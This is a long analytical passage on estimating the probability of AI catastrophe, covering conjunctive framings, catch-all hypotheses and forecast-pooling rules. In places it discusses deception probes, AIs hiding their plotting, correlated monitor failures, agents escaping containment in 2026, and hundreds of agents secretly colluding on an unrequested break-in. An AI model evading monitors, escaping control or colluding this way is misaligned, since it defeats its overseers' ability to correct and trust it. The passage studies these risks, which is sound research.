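Soares's own numbers also depended on how he divided the argument. He gave the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he quickly did the same for the six-premise version, he got 69 percent. Both versions include the 85 percent for AI arriving by 2070, and without it the results are 90 and 81 percent. Soares thought all his figures were too low, because he had probably not updated enough and because catastrophe could also happen in ways that Carlsmith's premises leave out. He may be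 right, but both corrections are judgements about AI, and he and the moderates disagree about how large they should be.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. Soares thinks this is the wrong way round. In his review he sketched an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 percent. Soares did not endorse these numbers. He used them to show that whichever outcome is described as needing every condition to hold will look unlikely.

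In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) listed many more things that have to go right, so ruin could happen in many separate ways. Some leading organisation has to know a way of using AI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and have enough time to carry it out without governments getting in the way. Alignment researchers have to see every lethal problem far enough ahead to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid leaking its technology. Soares concluded that ruin was more than 90 percent likely within his readers' lifetimes, before counting any risk from people misusing AI.

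MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument about the contest between AIs and people. It lists advantages an AI might have over humans, such as speed or mathematical ability, and holds that many of them would each be enough for the AI to win. If so, showing that an AI lacks one of them does little to show that humanity would win.

Moderates can describe the same future so that catastrophe, rather than survival, requires several things to happen. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a misaligned AI has to get past ordinary training, better alignment methods, and people watching for trouble, and then overcome the difficulty of defeating humanity. The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes this side too in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He says a short argument like Carlsmith's may give a low probability of catastrophe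 because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several separate things to happen. He would give some probability to each explanation, and complains that people around him accept the first and ignore the second. To him, causing a great disaster and then causing extinction seem like two distinct steps.

Long lists can also make catastrophe seem too likely. A commenter on Hanania's essay noted that one could list many ways AI might kill everyone, each with some probability, and conclude that humanity has almost no chance of escaping them all. By the same arithmetic Hanania used against the pessimists, ten independent routes to ruin at 20 percent each would give an 89 percent chance of catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse.

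### What would decide between them

We can compare the two pictures by asking, for each of Soares's requirements, how likely humanity is to survive if only that one fails. If the chance is usually close to zero, survival does need everything to go right. Some of his requirements look like this, especially seeing every lethal problem in time. Others don't, since a leak or a badly run organisation would make things worse without always being fatal. Soares himself says that some requirements can substitute for others, because a good enough technical solution might make coordination between organisations unnecessary. Carlsmith raised the same objection to the three-part sketch, noting that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If humanity had a 20 percent chance of surviving even when one or more of the three requirements failed, its overall chance of survival would rise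 from 22.5 percent to 38 percent.

In a comment on a copy of Soares's post, titotal objected that it leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. If people can often stop such an AI, a failure of alignment isn't automatically fatal, and Soares's requirements are less strict than they look. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is poor by the standards of what is possible. He pointed to the board game Go, where a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play after roughly 72 hours of practice against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint, not a proof. It is weaker evidence about a takeover, because an AI can practise Go against itself millions of times but can't practise defeating humanity.

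The defences on Bentham's Bulldog's list also need the opposite check, which is whether humanity would be safe if only one of them held. Harms thinks it often wouldn't be. Even if most superintelligences were aligned, a single hostile one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People could use an obedient AI to do something terrible, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog estimates separately at 8 percent. Or humans could gradually lose power because they can't compete. One protection can also weaken another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says that restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies may reduce some risks but make it more likely that a few people gain too much power, while spreading AI widely does the reverse.

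The chance that every defence fails also depends on whether they fail for the same reason. Suppose three defences each have a 30 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is deceptive enough to get past all of them, and that otherwise each fails independently one time in eight. Each defence still fails 30 percent of the time, but the chance that all three fail is now about 20 percent. An AI monitor built from the same model as the AI it watches could easily share its faults.

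Researchers can learn something about whether defences fail independently by seeing what happens after one fails. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but Hugging Face's own security caught them. This is slight evidence of independence, though the agents had not planned to evade everyone who might stop them.

The events of 2026 have not made everyone who reasons this way more optimistic. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raises his estimate to 17.42 percent, from 3.38 percent about a year earlier. He is now somewhat more hopeful that people will catch a rogue superintelligence in time, but he still puts the chance of that at only 30 percent.

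If survival requires several things to go right, shared causes support the moderates by making it more likely that all of them will. For example, if humanity has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of three independent requirements, it has a 12.5 percent chance of meeting them all. If there is instead a 40 percent chance that humanity turns out competent enough to meet all three, and otherwise a one-in-six chance of meeting each, the chance for each requirement is still 50 percent, but the chance of meeting them all is about 40 percent.

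Soares acknowledged that his requirements are linked through humanity's general competence, so adding more of them can't push his survival estimate below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He thought this chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID, and he allowed some further chance that his whole model was mistaken. His long list of requirements therefore doesn't establish near-certainty by itself. If a much more competent humanity would have a 60 percent chance of surviving, someone who sees no other hope can be 95 percent sure of catastrophe only if they give humanity at most about an 8 percent chance of being that competent.

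## Must a hopeful scenario say how humanity survives?

Pessimists often ask moderates to explain, step by step, how humanity survives. Many people who expect survival can give only an incomplete explanation, or none. If a hopeful scenario deserves weight only when someone can explain how it would happen, benign models lose much of their weight and near-certainty of doom becomes easier to defend.

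### Why pessimists want a mechanism

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with invited participants, most of them anonymous. In the edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one of them asked how he would redirect alignment research if he were in charge. He replied that he didn't know, and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle" that violated some part of his model of how AI works, which he also called a "positive model violation". Since nobody could say what the miracle would be, he thought the best preparation was to do the work that made sense without one. For example, he wanted trusted researchers to be able to run large machine learning projects in secret, because taking advantage of any miracle would probably require such a team.

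He used "miracle" to mean something his model doesn't predict, which need not be extremely improbable. One reader later used a lottery to explain the difference between an unlikely event and one that violates a model. Winning is a surprise, but winning without having bought a ticket would mean you had misunderstood how lotteries work. People understand the future of AI rather badly, unlike lotteries, so the reader expected some events, both good and bad, to violate anyone's model of AI.

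Yudkowsky was much less willing to rely on unexplained hopes when he judged plans. When somebody in the chat suggested making the public afraid of AI research, he objected that this had no "visualized victorious endgame", meaning a picture of how people end up safe. He argued that a two-year delay would achieve nothing if everyone then died, and that the fear might make it impossible to run the project that could take advantage of a miracle. An anonymous participant answered that this might happen, but not with a probability near 100 percent. The two were partly addressing different questions, because Yudkowsky was asking whether the suggestion was a good plan and the participant was asking how likely it was to fail.

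Yudkowsky also thinks vagueness hides contradictions. If someone never says what task an aligned AI is supposed to do, they can imagine a powerful AI when a critic objects that it would be useless, and a weak one when a critic objects that it would be dangerous. Each answer sounds reasonable, but no single AI fits both.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares looks for similar gaps in about a dozen research proposals. He thinks the hard part is keeping an AI aligned through the "sharp left turn", when its abilities suddenly broaden. One proposal is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that this assumes people can make an AI truthful and keep it truthful through that change. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably keep making diamonds afterward, even though a diamond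 is far easier to define than the truth.

Another proposal is to train a second system to report what the first one has learned. Soares expects the first system to develop concepts that the second can't interpret. If the second becomes capable enough to interpret them, people need a way to keep it honest, which is the problem they started with.

In one of the post's imaginary dialogues, a moderate suggests that something unexpected could make the problem easy. Soares asks for a specific idea, and the moderate can only propose training the AI with the known dangers in mind and hoping for the best. Soares wrote both parts and warns that he has probably misrepresented the people he had in mind. But the truthfulness example shows why asking for specifics is useful, since the missing step is easy to overlook until somebody asks for it.

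### Predicting survival without a route

Moderates can reply that a specific story is never more probable than the class of outcomes it belongs to. A traveller who misses the last train will almost certainly be home by the following evening, even though a taxi, a friend's car and the first morning train may each be unlikely. Likewise, the probability that humanity survives is at least as high as that of the most likely survival story, and usually higher.

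Pessimists hold that humanity's defeat is easy to predict even though the details are not. A moderate can likewise predict survival without saying how it will happen, but both need a reason to expect the outcome they predict. People can predict that a grandmaster will beat a novice without naming a single move, because they know how much stronger the grandmaster is. A moderate needs a comparable reason, such as evidence that people usually solve problems of this kind, or that many researchers are attacking this one in different ways.

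Soares accepts a reason of that sort. He expects even the research directions he likes to fail, but writes that he would start to think the odds might be good if there were a hundred such directions, mostly uncorrelated, with two hundred people working on them. If each direction independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 5 percent with five directions and about 63 percent with a hundred. Nobody would have to know in advance which one would succeed. In 2022 Soares was pessimistic mainly because so few people were working on the hard part, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". AI agents can now make many more attempts, as in Chen and colleagues' study, but the agents in that study worked on faults that people can already measure, and a hundred copies of one model may all overlook the same thing.

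The people with low estimates who answered Colbourn's question on the Effective Altruism Forum differed in how much they could say about outcomes other than doom. One thought the future had become harder to predict, which made it hard to commit to doom or any other outcome. He added that even if he put doom below 10 percent, he might not be able to describe the other possibilities. These views are consistent, but his uncertainty doesn't support an estimate below 10 percent. Someone who can't commit to any outcome has as much trouble justifying 90 percent confidence in survival as 90 percent confidence in doom. He also said that even a 1 percent chance of doom should make people highly concerned.

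Barnett, by contrast, gave a mechanism along with his ten-step story. He expected ordinary training to produce friendly AIs if developers reward good behaviour in an exhaustive range of situations, because being good is usually simpler for an AI than lying. Critics can examine this mechanism. Soares would ask what happens in situations that never came up in training, and another reader thought subtle misalignment could still ruin nearly everything of value in Barnett's future.

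In another online discussion, someone who put the chance of doom at 20 to 30 percent listed four hopes: that a fairly short description of something like "harmony and kindness" might work as a goal for AI, that different minds might converge on enough of morality, that AI might help people coordinate, and that people might use AI to expand alignment research enormously. A more pessimistic reader gave the first hope a 20 percent chance, the second 5 percent, and coordination good enough to delay dangerous AI 20 percent. About two-thirds of that reader's hope came from coordination. The two could see where they disagreed because the mechanisms had been named, though they still didn't agree.

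### Alexander's most likely scenario

In one of the more explicit scenarios, from Alexander's 2026 opinions post on Astral Codex Ten, automated researchers build deception probes good enough for people to trust a superintelligence with the rest of alignment. He expects AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs in 2031, and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. In between, some automated researchers misbehave in ways that look like scheming, and people argue about whether they are plotting or just unreliable. Training against the probes starts an arms race between better probes and AIs whose thinking becomes too convoluted for them to read. The probes win, with help from other alignment methods and because, in Alexander's words, all good things are correlated "in a very lucky way".

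A pessimist could object as soon as people hand over the research. Yudkowsky has compared asking for an AI that is weak enough to be safe and strong enough to do such work to asking for water that isn't wet. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he also predicted that developers would train away the visible signs of plotting and then congratulate themselves on having fixed the problem. People in Alexander's scenario could make this mistake because the probes would stop detecting deception whether the AIs became honest or learned to hide it. They would need some independent way to tell which had happened.

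The probes also have to keep working as the AIs change. Soares thinks interpretability would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI were easy to aim at a chosen goal, and the tools gave people a deep enough understanding to aim it. He doubts all three. Alexander's story depends mainly on the first, since he leaves the last stages of alignment to superintelligences that people have learned to trust, but Soares expects the tools to fail at the point where the story needs them.

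Alexander doesn't base his whole estimate on this story. He considers that the probes could fail, or that AIs could be good in some ways but still want humans gone. But he can also think of many other stories in which people win, and all of them would have to fail for misalignment to end in catastrophe. He puts the chance at 80 percent that the first AIs past the point of no return won't want to eliminate humanity. If, to use made-up numbers, his main story had four steps with chances of 70, 60, 60 and 70 percent, the whole story would have a probability of about 18 percent, and most of his 80 percent would come from other stories.

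If a pessimist then proved this one story impossible, and the proof had no bearing on the others, Alexander's 80 percent would fall only to about 76, because (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.76. A proof that no method tested on weak AIs works on a superintelligence would lower his estimate much further, since it would rule out most of the other stories too. A pessimist therefore gains little by finding faults in a moderate's favourite story unless the others share them.

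### Hypotheses nobody has formulated

Nobody has thought of all the ways humanity might survive, or all the ways it might not. The missing ones belong to the catch-all, which philosophers and statisticians have discussed for decades in connection with scientific theories. At a statistics forum published in 1962, the British statistician G.A. Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and said that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) contains these remarks.

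Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. Even in a careless kitchen the chance of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. Suppose that before testing she would have given contamination a 1 in 1,000 chance, and was otherwise sure that the kitchen was careless. If contaminated strips always test positive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of contamination to about 76 percent. When something happens that every hypothesis on the list makes very unlikely, the list is probably incomplete.

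But the inspector could do this calculation only after she had thought of contaminated strips. Until then, the catch-all meant only that neither of her hypotheses was right, and nobody can work out from that how likely five positive tests would be. The same problem arises with AI, because we can't work out the catch-all's weight or its survival chance from its definition.

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that people keep a catch-all on their list without giving it a numerical weight, as Wenmackers and Romeijn report. This is honest, but a pessimist who followed this advice couldn't state a single probability of catastrophe. Suppose the models on her list give humanity a 2 percent chance of survival overall. If the catch-all could have any weight up to 20 percent and any chance of survival, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 78 to 98 percent.

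In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, Shimony also defends a "tempering condition", under which every seriously proposed hypothesis starts with a high enough probability to have a chance of winning by the end of the investigation. How high that is for a benign model depends on how strong the evidence can get. If tests could favour the model by a factor of 1,000, a starting probability of 1 percent could rise to 91 percent. If the best evidence available before superintelligence could favour it only by a factor of 10, the same model would get no higher than about 9 percent, and it would have to start at about 9 percent to reach even odds. Dismissing a benign model at the start is therefore harder to justify when decisive tests are unavailable.

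But Shimony favors serious proposals over hypotheses nobody has suggested, and he warns that inquiry stops if people let unspecified doubts undermine every test. A moderate who answers each of the pessimists' arguments by saying that something unknown might be wrong with it does roughly what Shimony warns against.

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a reason to take the unknown more seriously. As *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) summarises his argument, scientists often become confident in a theory by eliminating its rivals, but there are very likely rivals that nobody has thought of and that fit the present evidence just as well. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised the same worry about light, asking why it couldn't be something other than the swarm of particles or the wave that physicists had considered.

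A pessimist who rejects gradual takeoff, easier alignment and useful warning shots, and concludes that no hope remains, is reasoning by elimination in this way. Stanford's argument has less force against a direct argument for catastrophe, such as the comparison with evolution. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* also disputes his claim that history shows there are unconceived alternatives in any particular field. It still holds that the main challenge is to find evidence that there probably aren't any, and suggests that a science may acquire such evidence in the long run. The study of superintelligence is still new, and nobody has yet been able to observe a superintelligence.

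If someone does think of a new model, its weight can come out of the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman compared the catch-all to a well from which new theories draw their probability while the old ones keep theirs. Suppose a person gives the catch-all a weight of 10 percent and a survival chance of 50 percent, which contributes 5 percentage points of hope. She then discovers a benign model and moves 4 of the 10 percent to it, with a survival chance of 80 percent. If she thinks the remaining 6 percent offers only a 30 percent chance, the total is

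0.04 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.05,

exactly as before. She has learned how humanity might survive, but she had already counted that hope. A new model raises the total only if it is more likely, or more hopeful, than she had allowed for when she didn't know what it was.

### Do surprises help or hurt?

Unknown factors can hurt as well as help, as Harms says, so a moderate can't treat all of the catch-all's probability as hope. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to doing so on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He considered existential risk one distant possibility among many and thought people should go ahead with AI.

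In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarised this reasoning as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, people would have no idea what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. He also showed that past cases are little help in estimating the risk. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution, and the earlier one has died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

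Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent. This rule doesn't settle the catch-all's chance of survival, because a person who divides the outcomes equally into extinction, permanent disempowerment and survival gives survival one-third. A person who can't see how humanity would survive can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that it won't.

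The answer depends on which outcomes surprises tend to favour. In rocketry, surprises usually make things worse. If engineers have misunderstood something about their rocket, it is far more likely to explode or miss its orbit than to get there on half the fuel. The rocket works only if many quantities stay within narrow limits, and nearly any mistake takes one of them outside. Surprises also upset long-range political forecasts, but there they favour whatever the forecaster ruled out. Someone who predicts the winner and margin of an election ten years ahead will probably be wrong because so many other results are possible.

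A surprise tends to prevent whichever outcome requires the most things to go right. Pessimists think that outcome is survival, so they expect unforeseen events to lead to catastrophe. Moderates can answer that near-certain catastrophe is itself a very confident forecast, and that a misaligned AI's takeover would also be a plan that surprises could disrupt. The point about takeover plans is weaker if the AI is far better than people at anticipating problems and recovering from them, as a superintelligence presumably would be.

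Whether doom is nearly certain can depend on whether surprises more often ruin humanity's plans or prove the forecast of doom wrong. If the catch-all has a weight of 20 percent and surprises usually ruin humanity's plans, the chance of survival within it might be 10 percent, which adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If surprises more often prove the forecast wrong, the chance within it might be 60 percent, which adds 12 points.

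AI has already surprised people in both reassuring and worrying ways. Language models learned about human values more easily than many people had expected. But AI has also advanced faster than most people expected, and in 2026 hundreds of agents secretly worked together on a break-in that nobody had asked for. This mixed record makes it hard to defend a survival chance close to zero, or close to one, for futures nobody has foreseen. However, these surprises came from AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and a surprise from a stronger one could be much harder to survive.

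## Does the rule for averaging decide the answer?

Someone who has assigned weights to her models, including some for the catch-all, still has to combine their probabilities into one. The calculations so far have used the weighted arithmetic mean. Many forecasters prefer a different average, which would let her give a dissenting model about five times as much weight and still be 95 percent sure of catastrophe.

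### Two ways of averaging

Linear pooling is another name for the weighted arithmetic mean. Logarithmic pooling, or geometric pooling, works with odds instead, so 99 percent becomes odds of 99 and 10 percent becomes odds of 1/9. The rule raises each of these odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

pooled odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × …

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds.

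Suppose the pessimists' model puts the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent and has 90 percent of the weight, while a benign model puts it at 10 percent and has the remaining weight. Linear pooling gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 90 percent. Logarithmic pooling gives odds of 99^0.9 × (1/9)^0.1, or about 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent. The table shows the results for other weights.

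| Weight on the 99 percent model | Weight on the 10 percent model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5 percent | 4.5 percent | 95 percent | 98.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| 76 percent | 24 percent | 78 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 54.5 percent | 77 percent |

Near-certainty therefore survives a dissenting model with a weight of 24 percent under the logarithmic rule, but only 4.5 percent under the linear one.

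The logarithmic rule is also much more sensitive to extreme claims. If the two models have equal weight and the pessimists' model puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.9999 percent instead of 99, the linear pool rises only from 54.5 to 55 percent, while the logarithmic pool rises from 77 to 99.7. If instead the pessimists' model stays at 99 percent and the benign model's probability drops from 10 percent to 0.1, the linear pool falls to about 50 percent and the logarithmic pool to 24. The logarithmic rule therefore favours the more extreme claim, which in this debate could come from either side.

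### One person, several models

Someone dividing her belief among mutually exclusive models has to use the linear rule. Suppose she thinks the benign model has a 10 percent chance of being right, and that humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving. This gives a 9 percent probability that the benign model is right and humanity survives. Her overall probability of survival can't be lower than that, because it includes this outcome. Yet the logarithmic pool puts survival at 2 percent, which contradicts her own estimates.

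A pessimist therefore can't justify near-certainty by switching to the logarithmic rule if her weights are probabilities that the models are right. The weights in a logarithmic pool are exponents and don't have to be such probabilities, so she could say that her 10 percent only measured how seriously she took the benign model. She would still need to say how likely that model is to be right, and that probability would go into the linear calculation.

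Two people who say 99 percent and 10 percent are a different case. Each may already have averaged over several models, each may know something the other doesn't, and both may be wrong. The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that a Bayesian would treat another person's opinion as evidence. That requires knowing how likely the person was to hold that opinion under each hypothesis. People often don't know this, so they need a simpler rule, and probability theory alone doesn't determine which one.

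The linear rule is also right for other people's opinions if exactly one of them is correct and nobody can tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 3.2 percent. If the two experts are equally likely to have the right probability, the answer is 5.5 percent.

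People who disagree about AI partly fit this description, since their estimates often differ because their worldviews do. If a pessimist expects the sharp left turn and a moderate doesn't, at most one of them is right about it, and averaging their odds would describe neither possibility. But they may also have noticed different facts, or judged the same facts more or less carefully, and then the logarithmic rule is at least a candidate.

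### Grouping, updating and certainty

Genest and Zidek (1986) and Dietrich and List (2016), among others, have studied how the two rules behave. Linear pooling gives the same answer however people group the outcomes, while the answer from logarithmic pooling can depend on the grouping. Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore define logarithmic pooling only for a stated list of outcomes.

Suppose one forecaster gives 90 percent to extinction, 5 percent to permanent disempowerment and 5 percent to survival, and another gives 5, 45 and 50. Their probabilities of catastrophe are then 95 and 50 percent. Averaging these linearly gives 72.5 percent, whether we pool the two kinds of catastrophe separately or together. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to one. It gives catastrophe 81 percent if we pool only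 catastrophe and survival, but 70 percent if we pool all three outcomes, even though the forecasters' beliefs are the same in both cases. This is awkward because people in the field use "doom" to mean extinction, disempowerment or both.

Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling because the result doesn't depend on whether forecasters pool or update first. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters put the probability of doom at 99 and 10 percent. Both then learn something that they agree is three times as likely if humanity will survive as if it won't. The logarithmic rule gives 52.5 percent in either order. The linear rule gives 28.5 percent if they pool first and 50.3 percent if they update first.

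This apparently serious fault in the linear rule comes from keeping the weights fixed. The optimist, who said 10 percent, thought this evidence much more likely to appear than the pessimist did, so its appearance should count in the optimist's favour. If the weights are probabilities of being right, Bayes' rule changes them from 50 percent each to about 73 percent for the optimist and 27 percent for the pessimist. Updating first and then pooling with the new weights also gives 28.5 percent. So the argument for logarithmic pooling works only if the evidence doesn't affect how much to trust each forecaster, and evidence about AI usually does.

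The rules also treat certainty differently. If one forecaster with any weight says 0 percent, the logarithmic pool is 0 percent, unless another says 100 percent, in which case the pool is undefined. In a linear pool, a forecaster who says 0 percent and has 10 percent of the weight makes the result only a tenth lower than it would be without them.

Sometimes one person's zero should rule out a possibility for the group. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees that the first toss lands heads, and the other sees that the second lands tails. Each can rule out half of the possible sequences, and together they know that the result was heads and then tails. Geometric pooling of their probabilities for the four sequences gives this answer, while the arithmetic mean gives it only one chance in three. Pettigrew and Weisberg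 add that if the two people can share so many probabilities, it would be easier just to tell each other what they saw. But these zeros come from watching a coin land. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0 or 100 percent has seen nothing comparable and is probably rounding.

### Which average forecasts better?

The main practical argument for the logarithmic rule is its record. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and a version that pushed the result further from 50 percent did better still. They measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores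 are better. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the forecasts did not follow the statistical pattern the method assumes, though the method worked anyway. Satopää and colleagues also chose the size of the push to suit the data on which they tested it.

Results from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, support the same conclusion. The table gives average Brier scores on 847 yes-or-no questions with known answers.

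| Average | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean does better in both columns, but the weights matter about twice as much as the rule. An arithmetic mean that gives recent forecasts more weight beats a geometric mean that weights all forecasts equally. On a later set of 330 questions, where forecasters were better calibrated, the gap between the rules was smaller, with scores of 0.094 and 0.090.

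Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from correcting overly cautious forecasts. Before 2020, Metaculus forecasts were about 22 percent too cautious by the site's own measure, so any rule that gives more extreme answers would have improved them. Later forecasts were only 4 percent too cautious. When each average was made more extreme by the amount that suited it best, the two had identical Brier scores. The geometric mean kept a small lead on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

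Which averaging rule people prefer may depend on which mistakes they care about. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 10 and 50 percent, and a person could pick one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean, 30 percent, guarantees the largest improvement over picking at random. Under the logarithmic score, the largest guaranteed improvement comes from the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 25 percent. Someone who thinks the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent is important has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and therefore the geometric mean of the odds.

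Most of this evidence also comes from questions on which the choice of rule hardly matters. In simulations with ten forecasts between 10 and 90 percent, the two averages usually differed by less than 3 percentage points. The rules did about equally well in a 1978 experiment in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, but almost all the probabilities lay between 5 and 95 percent. The rules differ greatly when one person says 99 percent and another says 1 percent, as in the AI debate. Forecasters on Metaculus also find out regularly whether they were right, while nobody who has put AI catastrophe at 99 percent or 1 percent has a record on questions like it.

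### When forecasters know different things

Any average of two identical forecasts is that same forecast, but this can be wrong. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that is four times as likely if an event will happen than if it won't. Each moves to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Averaging their forecasts still gives 80 percent because it doesn't combine the evidence.

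Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

Here the right value of a is 2, which turns odds of 4 into 16. If both people had read the same report, a would be 1, and they should stay at 80 percent. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes the differences between forecasters to the information they have and how they use it, and uses this to try to explain why extremising has often improved simple averages.

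The best value of a varies widely. *Aggregating forecasts* reports a range from about 1.2 to 3.9 in Satopää and colleagues' data. On the Metaculus questions, a value of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score in one comparison but worsened the logarithmic score. A value of 1.5 did better on more recent questions. Unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, some value will always improve past forecasts, but that value may not improve future ones.

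For AI, this choice could decide the dispute. If two equally weighted experts put the chance of doom at 99 and 10 percent, the logarithmic pool is 77 percent. Extremising by a factor of 2.5 raises it to 95 percent. A person could therefore get from two experts who disagree to near-certainty by using two techniques with good track records, without learning anything about AI.

To justify this, she would have to show that the experts hold separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg's work on a coin of unknown bias shows why that matters. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, they end up where one person would after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The pool is centered correctly but uses only half the evidence, since together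 they have seen 200 tosses. Multiplying without taking the square root would use all of it.

That repair fails if people pool more than once, because it counts the old evidence again each time. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people toss a coin once each, pool, toss again and pool again. They have seen one head in four tosses, but they end up with the opinions they would hold after seeing two heads in six. AI researchers have been reading and answering one another for about two decades, so they share much of their evidence. Extremising their forecasts would count many of their arguments twice.

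The coin example also favors the arithmetic mean for some forecasts. Suppose one person sees 90 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 50 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 140 heads in 200 tosses, so the chance of heads on the next toss is about 70 percent. If neither began with an opinion about the coin's bias, the first would forecast about 89 percent and the second 50 percent. The arithmetic mean of these forecasts is also about 70 percent, while the logarithmic (or geometric) pool is 74 percent. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the arithmetic mean of such forecasts often matches the result of geometrically pooling opinions about the underlying hypotheses. Overall, they call geometric pooling "a mixed bag".

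Extremising also depends on a starting point. The formula pushes odds away from 50 percent, which makes sense only if the forecasters began there. Suppose two forecasters began at 10 percent, and separate evidence moved each of them to 30. Someone with all the evidence would estimate about 62 percent, but squaring the odds would lower the pooled forecast from 30 percent to about 16. Researchers disagree about where to start with AI. Two independent estimates of 30 percent support a much higher probability if the starting point is the tiny extinction risk from past technologies, but a lower one if it is close to certain doom.

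### Averages and decisions

A common objection to the logarithmic rule concerns expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person can have either 10 units of something good for certain or a gamble that might yield 500. One expert puts the gamble's chance of succeeding at 10 percent, and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent, so the gamble is worth about 25 units and she should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1 percent, so the gamble is worth about 5 units and she should refuse.

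If the second expert had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5 percent, but the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.001 percent. By that figure, the gamble would look bad even if the prize were a thousand times larger. This seems wrong if there is an even chance that the first expert is right. Likewise, if one surveyor says that a house has a 50 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another says that it almost certainly won't, few people would sleep there, however confident the second surveyor was.

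The objection is persuasive when the person can't tell which expert is right. It is weaker if the second expert has inspected the gamble carefully and the first has only glanced at it. But then the person would naturally give the second expert more weight, which the linear rule also allows.

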